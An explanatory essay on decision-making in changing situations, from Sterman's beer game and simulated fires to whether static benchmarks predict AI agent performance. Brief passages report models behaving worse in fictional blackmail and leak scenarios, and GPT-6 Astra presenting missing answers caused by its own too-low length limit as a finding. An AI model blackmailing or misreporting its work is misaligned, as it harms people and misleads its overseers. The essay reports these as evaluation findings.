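Comparisons between occupations cannot show exactly where people go wrong when a situation responds to their decisions, so researchers build artificial situations whose rules they know. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) used a board game that MIT had developed to teach management students about economic dynamics. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Every week, each player ships beer to their customer and orders more from their supplier. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar.

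New beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players are not allowed to confer.

The players turned this small change into a boom and a slump. By the time it reached the brewery at the top of the chain, orders had grown to an average peak of 32 cases a week. Stocks ran out, then piled up far beyond what anyone needed. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had.

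Sterman represented that rule, and the players' own behaviour, with a formula:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods already on order)

An order cannot fall below zero. The number α is the share of any shortfall the player tries to correct in one week, and β is the share of the goods on order the player takes into account. A player with β = 1 counts all the goods on order, while a player with β = 0 ignores them until they arrive. Sterman compares the second player to a diner who, still hungry, orders another dinner every time the waiter passes.

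A simplified round with one player shows the effect. The player starts with 12 cases and wants to keep 12. Deliveries take exactly three weeks, and earlier orders will bring four cases in each of the first three weeks. Demand rises to eight in week 1, and the player expects it to stay there. One version of the player ignores goods on order and has a target of 12. The other counts them and has a target of 28, which is 12 in stock plus the 16 that should already be on the way when the player places an order. Both versions correct the whole shortfall at once (α = 1).

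| Week | Ignoring goods on order: stock | Order | Counting goods on order: stock | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The careful player sees in week 1 that three deliveries of four cases will leave the stock 12 short, orders those 12 once on top of the usual eight, and has solved the problem by week 4. The other player also orders the missing cases in week 1, but sees an even emptier shelf in week 2 and orders them again. This player buys 72 cases over the first five weeks instead of 52, and the extra 20 raise the stock from 12 to 32. The player then orders nothing for four weeks. In week 13 the stock runs out and the cycle begins again, although demand has not changed since week 1.

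When Sterman fitted the formula to 44 players, the average β was 0.34, so on average they acted as if about two-thirds of the beer on order did not exist. Only five players took more than two-thirds of it into account. One brewery player, who ignored everything on order (β = 0), responded to a rise in orders from four to 20 by raising production orders from four to 50, and later had 69 cases in stock. Another counted everything on order and smoothed out an even larger surge in the distributor's orders. Goldberg's effect also appeared here. A simulation that replaced the players with formulas of their own behaviour cut costs by about 5%, because the formulas did not vary from week to week.

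After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw what customer demand had looked like. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and blamed the customers for their losses. Some refused to believe the real figures. Many said they would do better with a better forecast, but a perfect forecast does not help a player who forgets what is on order. The players got plenty of feedback from the game but drew false conclusions from it.

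The factor of ten exaggerates how badly they played. Sterman chose the comparison rule's settings by simulating the same game, so the rule fitted a demand pattern that no player could know in advance. The players also had only one game, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions give no reason to expect skill after 90 minutes. Sterman suspects that the same error occurs across whole industries such as commercial construction, where firms cannot see what their competitors have already started, but he does not think managers in real companies forget their own orders.

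### Fires with late reports

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delay with the simulated forest fires described earlier. In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three causes of delay. Dead time is the wait before anything responds to an order. A time constant is the time an order needs to take effect, including the journey to the fire. An information delay is the time between that effect and the report of it. All three look the same from the command post, because no result is visible yet, but they call for different responses. If the number of crews a fire needs doubles every three minutes, a three-minute-old report gives half the number now needed.

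In Brehmer's early experiments, people soon learned to deal with travel time by sending many units quickly, but they had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that this is because players can watch the units crossing the map but have to infer the other delays. Even so, players did not adjust precisely for travel time. The ten students in their first experiment sent an average of 4.2 units to distant fires that needed four, but 3.2 to nearby fires that needed one.

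Brehmer and Elg then tried to teach the skill. They gave 46 students 60 practice fires, each of which needed one or two units. After every decision, the program showed "good" or demonstrated the correct solution. The students did not improve across the 60 fires, and they tended to send more units than they needed. Prompt, accurate feedback was not enough to teach the skill in a session of about 35 minutes, but fire chiefs have years to learn it.

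The scoring also exaggerated how foolish it is to send too many units. The students lost marks because the experimenters had asked them to use as few units as possible, but sending an unnecessary unit usually does little harm compared with letting a fire get out of control. Real fire services avoid the calculation too. Many American cities place their stations so that a crew can reach any house within a set number of minutes.

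### Governing a simulated town

Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues created a much more realistic task, a simulated town called Lohhausen. *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (Buchner, 1995) describes how participants governed it for eight two-hour sessions. They could change taxes, housing policy and working conditions, among other things, and more than 2,000 linked variables determined the results. The researchers' only instruction was to make sure that the town would prosper. To learn anything about the town's condition, participants had to think of a question and ask the experimenter.

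The less successful participants failed to grasp exponential growth. They followed single chains of cause and effect when the real causes formed a network, and they tended towards what Dörner called "intellectual emergency reactions". Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, reports that Dörner's team compared two kinds of training with none. The trained participants said the sessions had been useful, but they governed the town no better than the untrained ones.

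Nobody can calculate the best policy for a system of this size, so it is hard to tell how far the participants fell short of it. Results in simulated worlds also depend on details that should not matter. In another experiment that Buchner describes, people had to control an epidemic in a small town. Those who believed it was smallpox took more time and did better than those who believed it was influenza, although the simulation was the same. A score from a single scenario may therefore depend as much on the story as on the person.

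### Fixation

Fixation is the failure to revise a first diagnosis as the evidence changes. It is especially dangerous in dynamic tasks because a diagnosis that was right at the start can become wrong as the situation changes.

A failure of judgment can also develop through a series of steps that each seem reasonable. In an invented case from anaesthesia, a patient is hard to ventilate, and the anaesthetist thinks tightened airways are four times as likely as a blocked breathing tube. Three new signs then appear one after another, such as a lack of response to the drug that usually opens the airways. Each sign is twice as likely with a blocked tube as with tightened airways. If the signs are independent, the odds in favour of tightened airways should fall from 4:1 to 2:1, then 1:1, then 1:2, making a blocked tube the more likely explanation.

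An anaesthetist who instead compares each sign with the original opinion, carrying nothing over from earlier signs, lowers the odds from 4:1 to 2:1 every time. Tight airways remain the likelier cause, and each sign looks like an oddity to explain away. The intensive care nurses in Militello's study avoided this error by watching how signs accumulated.

Experience offers some protection. Larrick and Feiler report that experienced physicians tend to reason from the symptoms to the explanation that best fits them. Novices more often start with a suspected cause and check whether the symptoms match, which tends to produce a worse fit. Kahneman and Klein regard recognizing when a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of expertise.

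But prior knowledge can also cause the problem. In an experiment by Jens Beckmann, which Buchner describes, people had to control a system with three inputs and three outputs. Some saw an abstract machine with dials and gauges, and they learned how it worked. Others saw a cherry tree that needed water, light and warmth, and they learned nothing, even though the underlying equations were identical. Buchner's explanation is that they held on to their existing ideas about trees.

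### What to compare an AI model with

Test writers often use expert opinion as the answer key. That works where outcomes have shown the experts to be right, but in a low-validity environment it can penalise a better answer. If clinicians' judgments had been the key for Goldberg's formulas, every case in which a formula was right and the clinician it was modelled on was wrong would have counted as the formula's mistake. Scoring a model on how closely it follows an expert's method can cause the same problem. An AI model that compares ten options before acting does not decide as a fire commander does, but this matters only if the comparison takes too long or leads to a worse choice.

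A poor result in a changing situation also means little without a comparison. A team of AI models that ran up five times the benchmark cost in the beer game would still incur only half the costs of Sterman's average human team. A simple ordering rule would beat both. A useful evaluation therefore needs results from skilled people and from a simple rule, both given the same information as the model.

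### What feedback an AI model has had

Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that trust in an AI model's judgment should depend on what feedback the model has had from the kind of setting where it will act. This is an argument by analogy, not an experimental finding.

Much of what a model learns comes from text. Developers then train it on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result and give fast, clear feedback on a great many attempts. For firefighting and hospital care, the model depends more on written accounts. The people writing them usually knew the outcome and chose the facts that explained it, and disasters are written up more often than uneventful shifts. A model trained on such accounts might learn what experts say about fires without learning how often a faint warning sign is a false alarm.

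Models can still learn a great deal from text. Larrick and Feiler stress that human experts do not learn everything from their own cases either. Medical students learn the results of thousands of past studies before they meet patients. Developers can also give models inexpensive practice in simulators, as airlines do with pilots. A model can also answer the same question many times and average the results, which would remove some of the random variation that made Goldberg's clinicians less accurate, but not any error that all the answers share.

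Practice in a simulator helps only if the simulator resembles the place where the model will work. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes a paper on learning environments that distinguishes the setting where someone acquires information from the setting where they use it. If simulated reports always arrive on time, they give a model no evidence that real ones may be out of date. Beckmann's cherry tree suggests a way to test whether a model's prior knowledge interferes with its learning. A tester could give the model the same changing system twice, once with familiar labels and once with abstract ones, and see whether it learns more with the abstract labels.

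## Whether test scores predict performance in people and in AI models

For about a century, psychologists have compared job applicants' test scores with their later job performance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) combines many of these comparisons into one estimate for each selection method. Each estimate is a correlation with job performance, which most of the studies measured by supervisors' ratings.

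Correlations are easier to interpret as probabilities. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that the higher scorer of two people is also the better worker is

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, the same as a coin toss, and a correlation of 1 gives 100%.

| Selection method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
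|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Assessment centre | 0.29 | 59% |
| Situational judgment test | 0.26 | 58% |

In a work sample, applicants do part of the job. An assessment centre gives them several simulated exercises, such as a role-played meeting. A situational judgment test describes a problem at work and asks how they would respond. In these estimates, knowledge tests predict performance at least as well as work samples and assessment centres, even though those methods are more realistic. But the estimates come from different studies of different jobs, so small differences between the rows mean little.

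*The Validity and Incremental Validity of Knowledge Tests, Low-Fidelity Simulations, and High-Fidelity Simulations* (Lievens and Patterson, 2011) compared three selection methods on the same 196 applicants for general practitioner training in Britain. A knowledge test, a situational judgment test and an assessment centre that simulated the job all predicted how well the doctors later did their jobs. Adding the judgment test to the knowledge test improved the prediction, and adding the assessment centre improved it again.

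Patient outcomes are better evidence than supervisors' ratings, which are only opinions. In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that each standard deviation increase in a doctor's clinical knowledge exam score was associated with about a 4% lower risk of death for patients. If 100 in every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, that is four fewer deaths. The effect is too small to predict much about any one doctor. Still, treating hospital patients is a dynamic decision task, and scores on a written exam taken years earlier somewhat predicted how well doctors did it.

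### Why the human results may not apply to AI models

Someone who passes a medical exam has usually spent years around patients. Students who learn more from lectures probably learn more on the wards too, so the exam score partly reflects practical skill that the exam doesn't test. An AI model can acquire the written knowledge without the practice. Getting the same score as a doctor is therefore good evidence that the model has similar knowledge, but much weaker evidence of similar practical skill.

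Exams for people can also leave out abilities that every candidate has. A medical licensing exam does not need to test whether a doctor notices that an hour has passed or remembers which patient is in the room. An AI model may lack these abilities, and a static benchmark modelled on a human exam will not test them.

Static scores might predict performance better for AI models than for people, though only data from AI models can settle this. A worker's performance depends on health, motivation and relations with the boss, which test scores don't measure. Developers also train their models on similar text with similar methods, so a single general ability may account for most of the differences between models.

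### Forecasting agent scores from 100 questions

The best case for static questions comes from *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), which tried to forecast a model's performance on long agent tasks from its answers to short, self-contained questions. The four agent benchmarks cover fixing bugs in real software, fixing bugs whose reports include screenshots, writing tests that expose bugs, and researching questions on the web. *PACE* estimates that a single bug-fixing task costs $1.19 to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about $595 for all 500 tasks in that benchmark. Most of the short questions cost less than two cents each.

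The method works as follows:

1. Collect 14 models' answers to about 44,000 questions from 19 existing benchmarks, along with each model's score on the agent benchmark.
2. Set one model aside. Among the other 13, look for questions that the better agents tend to get right and the worse ones tend to get wrong, or the reverse. Give extra weight to some questions that capture broad differences between models across the whole collection.
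3. Keep 100 questions and find the weighted sum of their results that best matches the 13 known agent scores.
4. Apply the same weights to the answers of the model set aside, and compare the forecast with its real agent score.
5. Repeat until every model has had a turn at being set aside.

| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
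| Web research (GAIA) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| Fixing bugs with screenshots (SWE-bench Multimodal) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| Writing tests (SWT-Bench) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

Twenty-five questions were enough to order 84% of pairs correctly, and 500 questions raised this to 89%. Both figures are far better than the 58% to 64% for the hiring methods above. A developer could get a useful answer in minutes about whether this week's version of a model is a better agent than last week's.

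With so few models and so many questions, some combination of questions will match almost any set of scores by luck. Song and colleagues show this with a standard method that chooses the questions and their weights together. It reproduced the known agent scores with an average error of half a point and a rank correlation of 0.99. For models left out of the fitting, the error rose to 5.7 points and the correlation fell to 0.46. Their own method forecasts such models much more accurately, but it is still sensitive to its details. Leaving out the step that accounts for noise in the agent scores reduces the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified from 0.67 to 0.39.

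SWE-bench Verified tests bug fixing using only text, yet 63 of the 100 questions that best predicted performance on it were visual puzzles or questions about pictures of web pages. Song and colleagues explain that the leading models already answer most ordinary coding questions correctly, so those questions no longer distinguish between them, while the visual ones do. The visual questions therefore have predictive validity without much construct validity. A developer who trained a model on visual puzzles would raise its predicted score without making it better at fixing bugs. Song and colleagues warn that this could happen if their list of questions became widely known, and suggest refreshing it or keeping it private.

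They also warn that errors may grow for a model with a new design or kind of training, because the weights come from older models. All four agent benchmarks ran agents in the same software framework, so it is unclear whether the method would work with others.

For changing situations, the main limitation is the choice of target tasks, such as fixing a bug, which doesn't get worse while an agent reads the code. These results are strong evidence that static questions can predict performance on long tasks, but they leave open whether they can do so when the situation keeps changing. The method could help answer that too, but it would first need scores to learn from, which means running about a dozen models through a changing task.

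### Questions taken from agents' own tasks

*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) tests models with static questions that resemble what an agent faces. Its 1,000 multiple-choice questions come from 23 existing datasets and cover web browsing, first-person video, robotics, games and spatial planning. A typical web question shows a phone screen, states the user's goal, lists the actions so far and offers four possible next actions. The best of the 22 models tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 58.5% correctly.

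Model rankings on AgentVQA had a rank correlation of 0.67 with those on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, and 0.59 with those on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The correlation with a chart-reading test was only 0.44. Gupta and colleagues conclude that good results on general benchmarks do not reliably predict competence as an agent. However, AgentVQA is itself a static benchmark. These correlations show that static tests with different content rank models differently, but they do not directly measure how well any model would do in a task that responds to its actions.

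SpatialWorld is an interactive benchmark in which models act in simulated environments. Across 12 models, scores on its physical tasks had a rank correlation of 0.895 with scores on the spatial-planning part of AgentVQA, a static benchmark. So a well-matched static test can rank models in nearly the same order as an interactive one.

The other four parts of AgentVQA agreed less well with SpatialWorld, which suggests that the content of a question may matter more than its format. But Gupta and colleagues do not report how well MMMU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond predicted SpatialWorld scores for the same 12 models, a comparison needed to establish this. If a general science test had also reached 0.85, writing 1,000 special questions would have added very little. The correlation of 0.895 is also uncertain because there are so few models, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to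 0.97.

Making the questions suitable for scoring also removed some of what makes real decisions hard. Automated checks removed 45% of the candidate questions, and human reviewers rejected about 60% of the rest as ambiguous, wrong or too easy, leaving about 22%. In one example, the goal was to delete an account with the taxi service Lyft. An agent could either open the Lyft app directly or find it through the list of apps, so the question had no single right answer until a reviewer repaired it. This editing is sensible for an exam, but real tasks include many choices where several actions would work.

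AgentVQA also shows that a static question can easily include some history by listing earlier actions. When Gupta and colleagues removed this list from two sets of phone-navigation questions, average accuracy across five models fell by about 10 percentage points. A test without that history would have understated what the models could do.

The amount of reasoning also makes a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 55% of the questions correctly with its reasoning set to high and 38% with reasoning switched off. On web questions its score fell from 47% to 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing. More reasoning normally takes more time, so in a fast-moving situation the lower score may be the relevant one. A single static score hides this choice. (More reasoning does not always help. One smaller model, GLM-4.1V, did slightly worse with it, because it sometimes got stuck repeating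 the same thought.)

### Correlations from small groups of models

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. Their audit shows how quickly correlations can change when researchers add models. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads the record of an agent's actions and judges whether the agent did anything unsafe.

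The share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. Another early result suggested that models which did well on this measure did badly on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents refuse harmful tasks. That correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a study of only one of those groups could have reported a strong link that disappears in the full set.

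Part of the problem was the choice of measure. A model that calls every record harmless gets a perfect score on harmless records, whether or not it understands them. MMLU scores hardly predicted accuracy on harmless records alone. When Wang and colleagues used the same answers to average each model's accuracy on harmless and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU across the same 20 models was 0.71.

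R-Judge's official measure has its own flaw. It is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, even though all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If researchers judged a static test by how well it predicted F1, they would penalize it for ranking those five models above a program that cannot distinguish the records at all.

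In the same audit, Wang and colleagues tested static benchmarks more directly. They combined each model's MMLU and GPQA scores and compared them with its success on 40 customer-service tasks in which the agent exchanges many messages with a customer. The rank correlation was 0.60 across 20 models. By the formula above, the model with the higher static score would be the better agent in about 70% of pairs. These tasks are closer to dynamic decisions than bug fixing is, because the customer's replies depend on what the agent has done, but the situation doesn't get worse while the agent thinks.

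In fictional scenarios that gave models a motive to blackmail someone or leak information, models that did better on the same static scores behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. A buyer who chose a customer-service agent by static scores would tend to get one that completes more tasks but is more likely to misbehave under pressure. With only 21 models, this result could easily change too, but it is a reason to ask which outcome a static score is supposed to predict.

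### Choosing among the best models

Most buyers choose among a few leading models, not among all the models that researchers have tested. Test scores usually correlate less strongly with performance when the models being compared have similar scores, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball much better across the whole population than among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

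Suppose r is the correlation across all models, and the static scores of the leading models spread only a fraction s as widely as those of the whole group. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among the leading models is

r(leading) = r × s ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × s²)

If static scores and agent performance correlate at 0.8 across all models, and the leading models have a quarter of the overall spread in static scores, the correlation among the leaders is 0.2 ÷ √0.4 = 0.32. The chance that the model with the higher static score is the better agent then falls from 80% across all models to 60% among the leaders.

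This may be why the PACE study's forecasts for SWE-bench Verified had both the smallest average error and the lowest rank correlation. If ten models all score between 74% and 80%, a guess of 77% for each is never off by more than three points, but it doesn't show which model is best. A forecast can therefore have a small average error and still fail to tell the top models apart.

Employers see only how the people they hired perform, which also complicates the human figures. Researchers adjust their correlations upward to correct for this restriction of range. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had adjusted too much. They estimated a correlation of 0.31 for tests of general mental ability, compared with 0.51 in the best-known earlier estimate. Specialists still disagree about the right adjustment.

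A shared general ability can produce a high correlation between tests that have little else in common. Suppose general ability has a correlation of 0.9 with static scores and 0.8 with success in changing situations, and nothing else connects static scores to success. Static scores will then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with success. But if two models have equal general ability, a difference in their static scores wouldn't help predict which would handle a fire better. Predicting that would require another test, perhaps one that measures whether each model habitually checks for new reports.

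Even a correct ranking leaves the success rate unknown. The PACE method can forecast one because it starts from other models' real agent scores. Imagine four older models that score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a static test and complete 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of an agent's tasks. The obvious rule is to subtract 40, so a new model that scores 95% should complete 55%. There are two ways this forecast can go wrong:

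- The new model's developer may have trained it towards the static test. If ten of its points came from this and did not improve its ability, it will complete only 45% of the tasks.
- The task may change. If events start to move twice as fast and every model's success rate halves, every forecast will be about twice too high.

Running two or three models on the new version of the task can reveal the second error, but adding more static questions would not.

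### Scores on real work

Tests on real work are a tougher check because people outside the benchmark need the results. In the October tests by Hong and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. The two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so the index predicted the result well.

A month later, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which again averaged 65%, even though the two models roughly tied on the index. Anyone choosing between them for this kind of work based only on benchmark scores would have missed this difference.

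The 17-point gap between the two tied models is compatible with a strong overall correlation between benchmark scores and performance on real work. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and scores on the work have a standard deviation of 15 points across models. For two models with the same index score, the difference on the work would then have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.8²) × √2, or about 13 points. Nearly one tied pair in five would differ by 17 points or more, so even with a strong correlation, a single choice based on the index can be wrong by a wide margin.

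In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. The players in the beer game made a similar mistake when they blamed customers for swings that their own orders had caused. A written question about someone else's flawed experiment could test whether a model spots the flaw, but not whether it would recognise the effects of its own earlier choice.

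Epoch's averages are also an imperfect measure of progress. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks as soon as models master them, the average will understate how much of the original work the models can do. The 65% may also come mostly from the easier requirements, since models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment.

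Another work benchmark ranks the two leading models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law, finance and biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. They chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate, while Epoch chose work that its own staff do. Both choices are reasonable, but they lead to different winners, so realistic tasks alone do not ensure that a test predicts performance in other jobs.

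Kan and colleagues also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering. This agrees with Lee's finding that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, led Epoch's overall index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software benchmarks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private code licensed from companies, with Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. So the software benchmarks predicted the order of these two models on software work, and the overall index did not. This fits the idea that tests predict performance better when their content matches the work, although with only two models a random guess would be right half the time.

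Success on that private code was low, with Fable 5.1 resolving 38.8% of its attempts. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and its 640 scored attempts average eight per task for each of the eight setups. Repeating a task shows how consistent an agent is on that task but gives little evidence about its performance on other tasks. The margin of error would be about 11 points either way if Fable 5.1's 80 attempts were fully independent, and about 30 points if it always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others. The true margin is probably in between, so the result is too uncertain to use as an estimate for other companies' code.

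METR's time horizons are meant to measure the level of ability directly. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, a success rate much too low for a hospital or a fire service. How much shorter tasks must be for higher reliability depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the length of a task doubles. A model with a 27-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on tasks of 27 ÷ 4 = 6.75 hours. It reaches 95%, or 19 to 1, only on tasks of about 1.4 hours. These odds are invented, but a buyer would learn more from the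 same calculation with real data than from the headline horizon.

Some of METR's newest tasks also require judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on these. It attributes the faster gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a computer checks and rewards a model's attempts.

Uneven gains like these could make forecasts based on past models less accurate. If training raises scores on checkable questions faster than it improves judgment, a rule fitted to last year's models will overestimate how well this year's models perform. The rule could also underestimate performance, since METR saw models' results on judgment tasks improve markedly within a year. The relationship between static scores and performance therefore needs to be rechecked with each generation of models.

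## Experiments with AI agents in environments that change

Researchers can measure how a changing situation affects an AI agent by giving it the same task in two environments. One pauses until the agent decides, while the other is asynchronous, meaning that time passes and events occur whether or not the agent acts. Several groups published similar comparisons in 2026. Some let time pass while the model thought, and others varied when the agent received information or disrupted its plan halfway through.

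### A clock that runs while the model thinks

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The phone's clock keeps running while the model works out its next step, and new messages can arrive in the meantime. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who is going to order the cab to a meeting, and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. A program compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of correct actions, and checks whether the agent acted at the right time.

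The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high, averaged 42% across seven kinds of task but scored zero on the time-sensitive ones. This difference between kinds of task is more interesting than the scores themselves. The results came out in February 2026 and cover models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how today's best models would score.

| Model | Search | Adaptability | Time-sensitive |
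|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 26% | 19% | 5% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 64% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60% | 38% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 18% | 7% |

In a search task, the agent has to find a fact on the phone, such as which city most of the user's friends live in. In an adaptability task, something changes partway through. For example, a friend suggests another time for a house viewing, and the agent has to update the calendar. More reasoning helped GPT-5 with both kinds of task but made it miss more deadlines.

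Froger and colleagues then ran the time-sensitive tasks again with the clock stopped while the model thought. The score of GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8% to 27%. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of these tasks, but was always too late when the clock kept running. It still failed the other two-thirds. Some of those tasks require several actions at almost the same moment, and the testers' software let the agent take only one at a time.

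Search tasks are the Gaia2 tasks most like static questions, because the agent only has to find one right answer. Across the 14 models and settings with published scores, search scores have a rank correlation of 0.80 with adaptability scores but only 0.12 with scores on time-sensitive tasks. These figures are rough, since several of the 14 are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Still, a question-answering score seems to predict well which models cope with change, but hardly at all which ones act in time.

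### Thinking longer or acting in time

More thinking usually improves a decision, but the chance to carry it out may disappear in the meantime. Suppose a model chooses the right action 60% of the time after thinking for one minute, 80% after two minutes and 90% after four. Suppose also that opportunities disappear at a steady rate, so that half are gone after h minutes. If the model thinks for t minutes, then

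chance of success = accuracy × 2^(−t/h)

| Thinking time | Nothing changes | Half gone in 30 minutes | Half gone in 3 minutes | Half gone in 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60% | 59% | 48% | 30% |
| 2 minutes | 80% | 76% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 minutes | 90% | 82% | 36% | 6% |

A static test measures only the "nothing changes" column. The longest thinking time is best there and when the situation changes slowly. When half the opportunities disappear within a minute, the shortest thinking time is best, even though it gives the least accurate choices.

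*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal in a shooting game. In the game's single-player level, the player collects coins while gun turrets fire. One version pauses until the model chooses its next move. The other advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and the character stands still unless a new move has arrived. The models played with extended reasoning switched off. Scores run from 0 to 1.

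| Player | Typical time per decision | Game waits | Advances every 250 ms | Advances every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 seconds | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 seconds | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 seconds | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Bot following fixed rules | almost none | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The "game waits" column did not predict the best player in the 250-millisecond version. Gemini was by far the best when the game waited, but in the 250-millisecond version it fell behind the bot and Qwen 3.5 27B, a smaller model that decides about 15 times as fast.

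To check that delay was the cause, Wang and colleagues slowed Qwen down by up to three seconds per decision. Its average score across the game's four levels fell from 0.33 to 0.12. In the levels where models played against each other, some of the weakest models scored slightly higher in real time than when the game waited for each decision, probably because their stronger opponents played worse. A score that depends on beating other models can therefore hide a general decline in performance.

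The effect depends heavily on the task. In a cooperative level of the shooting game, Gemini's success rate was 70% when the game waited for its decisions and 5% at 40 milliseconds. In a building game it fell only from 45% to 40%, and in a cooking game it stayed at 55%. Running a game in real time does little harm to a slow agent if little important happens between its decisions.

Part of the collapse in the shooting game also comes from how the software connects the model to the character. At 40 milliseconds per step, about 80 steps of the game pass while Gemini makes one decision. Each decision produces one tiny movement, so the character stands still almost all the time. A human player would hold down a key to keep moving. Software that turned a command such as "run to that coin" into a series of movements might raise the score without any change to the model.

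More elaborate software does not always help. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini a memory and let it reason in several rounds before each move. These additions improved its play when the game paused for each move, but they also raised the time per decision to 5.9 seconds. When the game ran at 40 milliseconds per step, Gemini did worse than without them.

### Results that arrive one at a time

Many agents now work in teams. A main agent divides a job among other copies of the model, called subagents, and combines their results. If the main agent keeps working while it waits, a result can be out of date by the time it arrives. For example, one subagent may report that a program has passed its tests, and then another subagent's cleanup changes the code. The first report was true, but it no longer applies to the current program, and the main agent gets no warning of this.

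*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of delivering subagents' results to a main agent. In the batched version, the main agent receives all the results together after every subagent has finished. In the asynchronous version, it continues working and receives them one by one. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because the researchers changed only the delivery and kept the tasks, models, tools, and limits on time and steps the same.

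Messages normally arrive at unpredictable times, which would make two runs hard to compare. A control program therefore holds each result until the main agent reaches a particular point in the task. In the example above, it would hold the news of the cleanup until the main agent had seen the test report. After each delivery, the main agent can respond up to four times to deal with the result before the next one can arrive. These rules make the test repeatable, but they remove the unpredictable timing of real messages.

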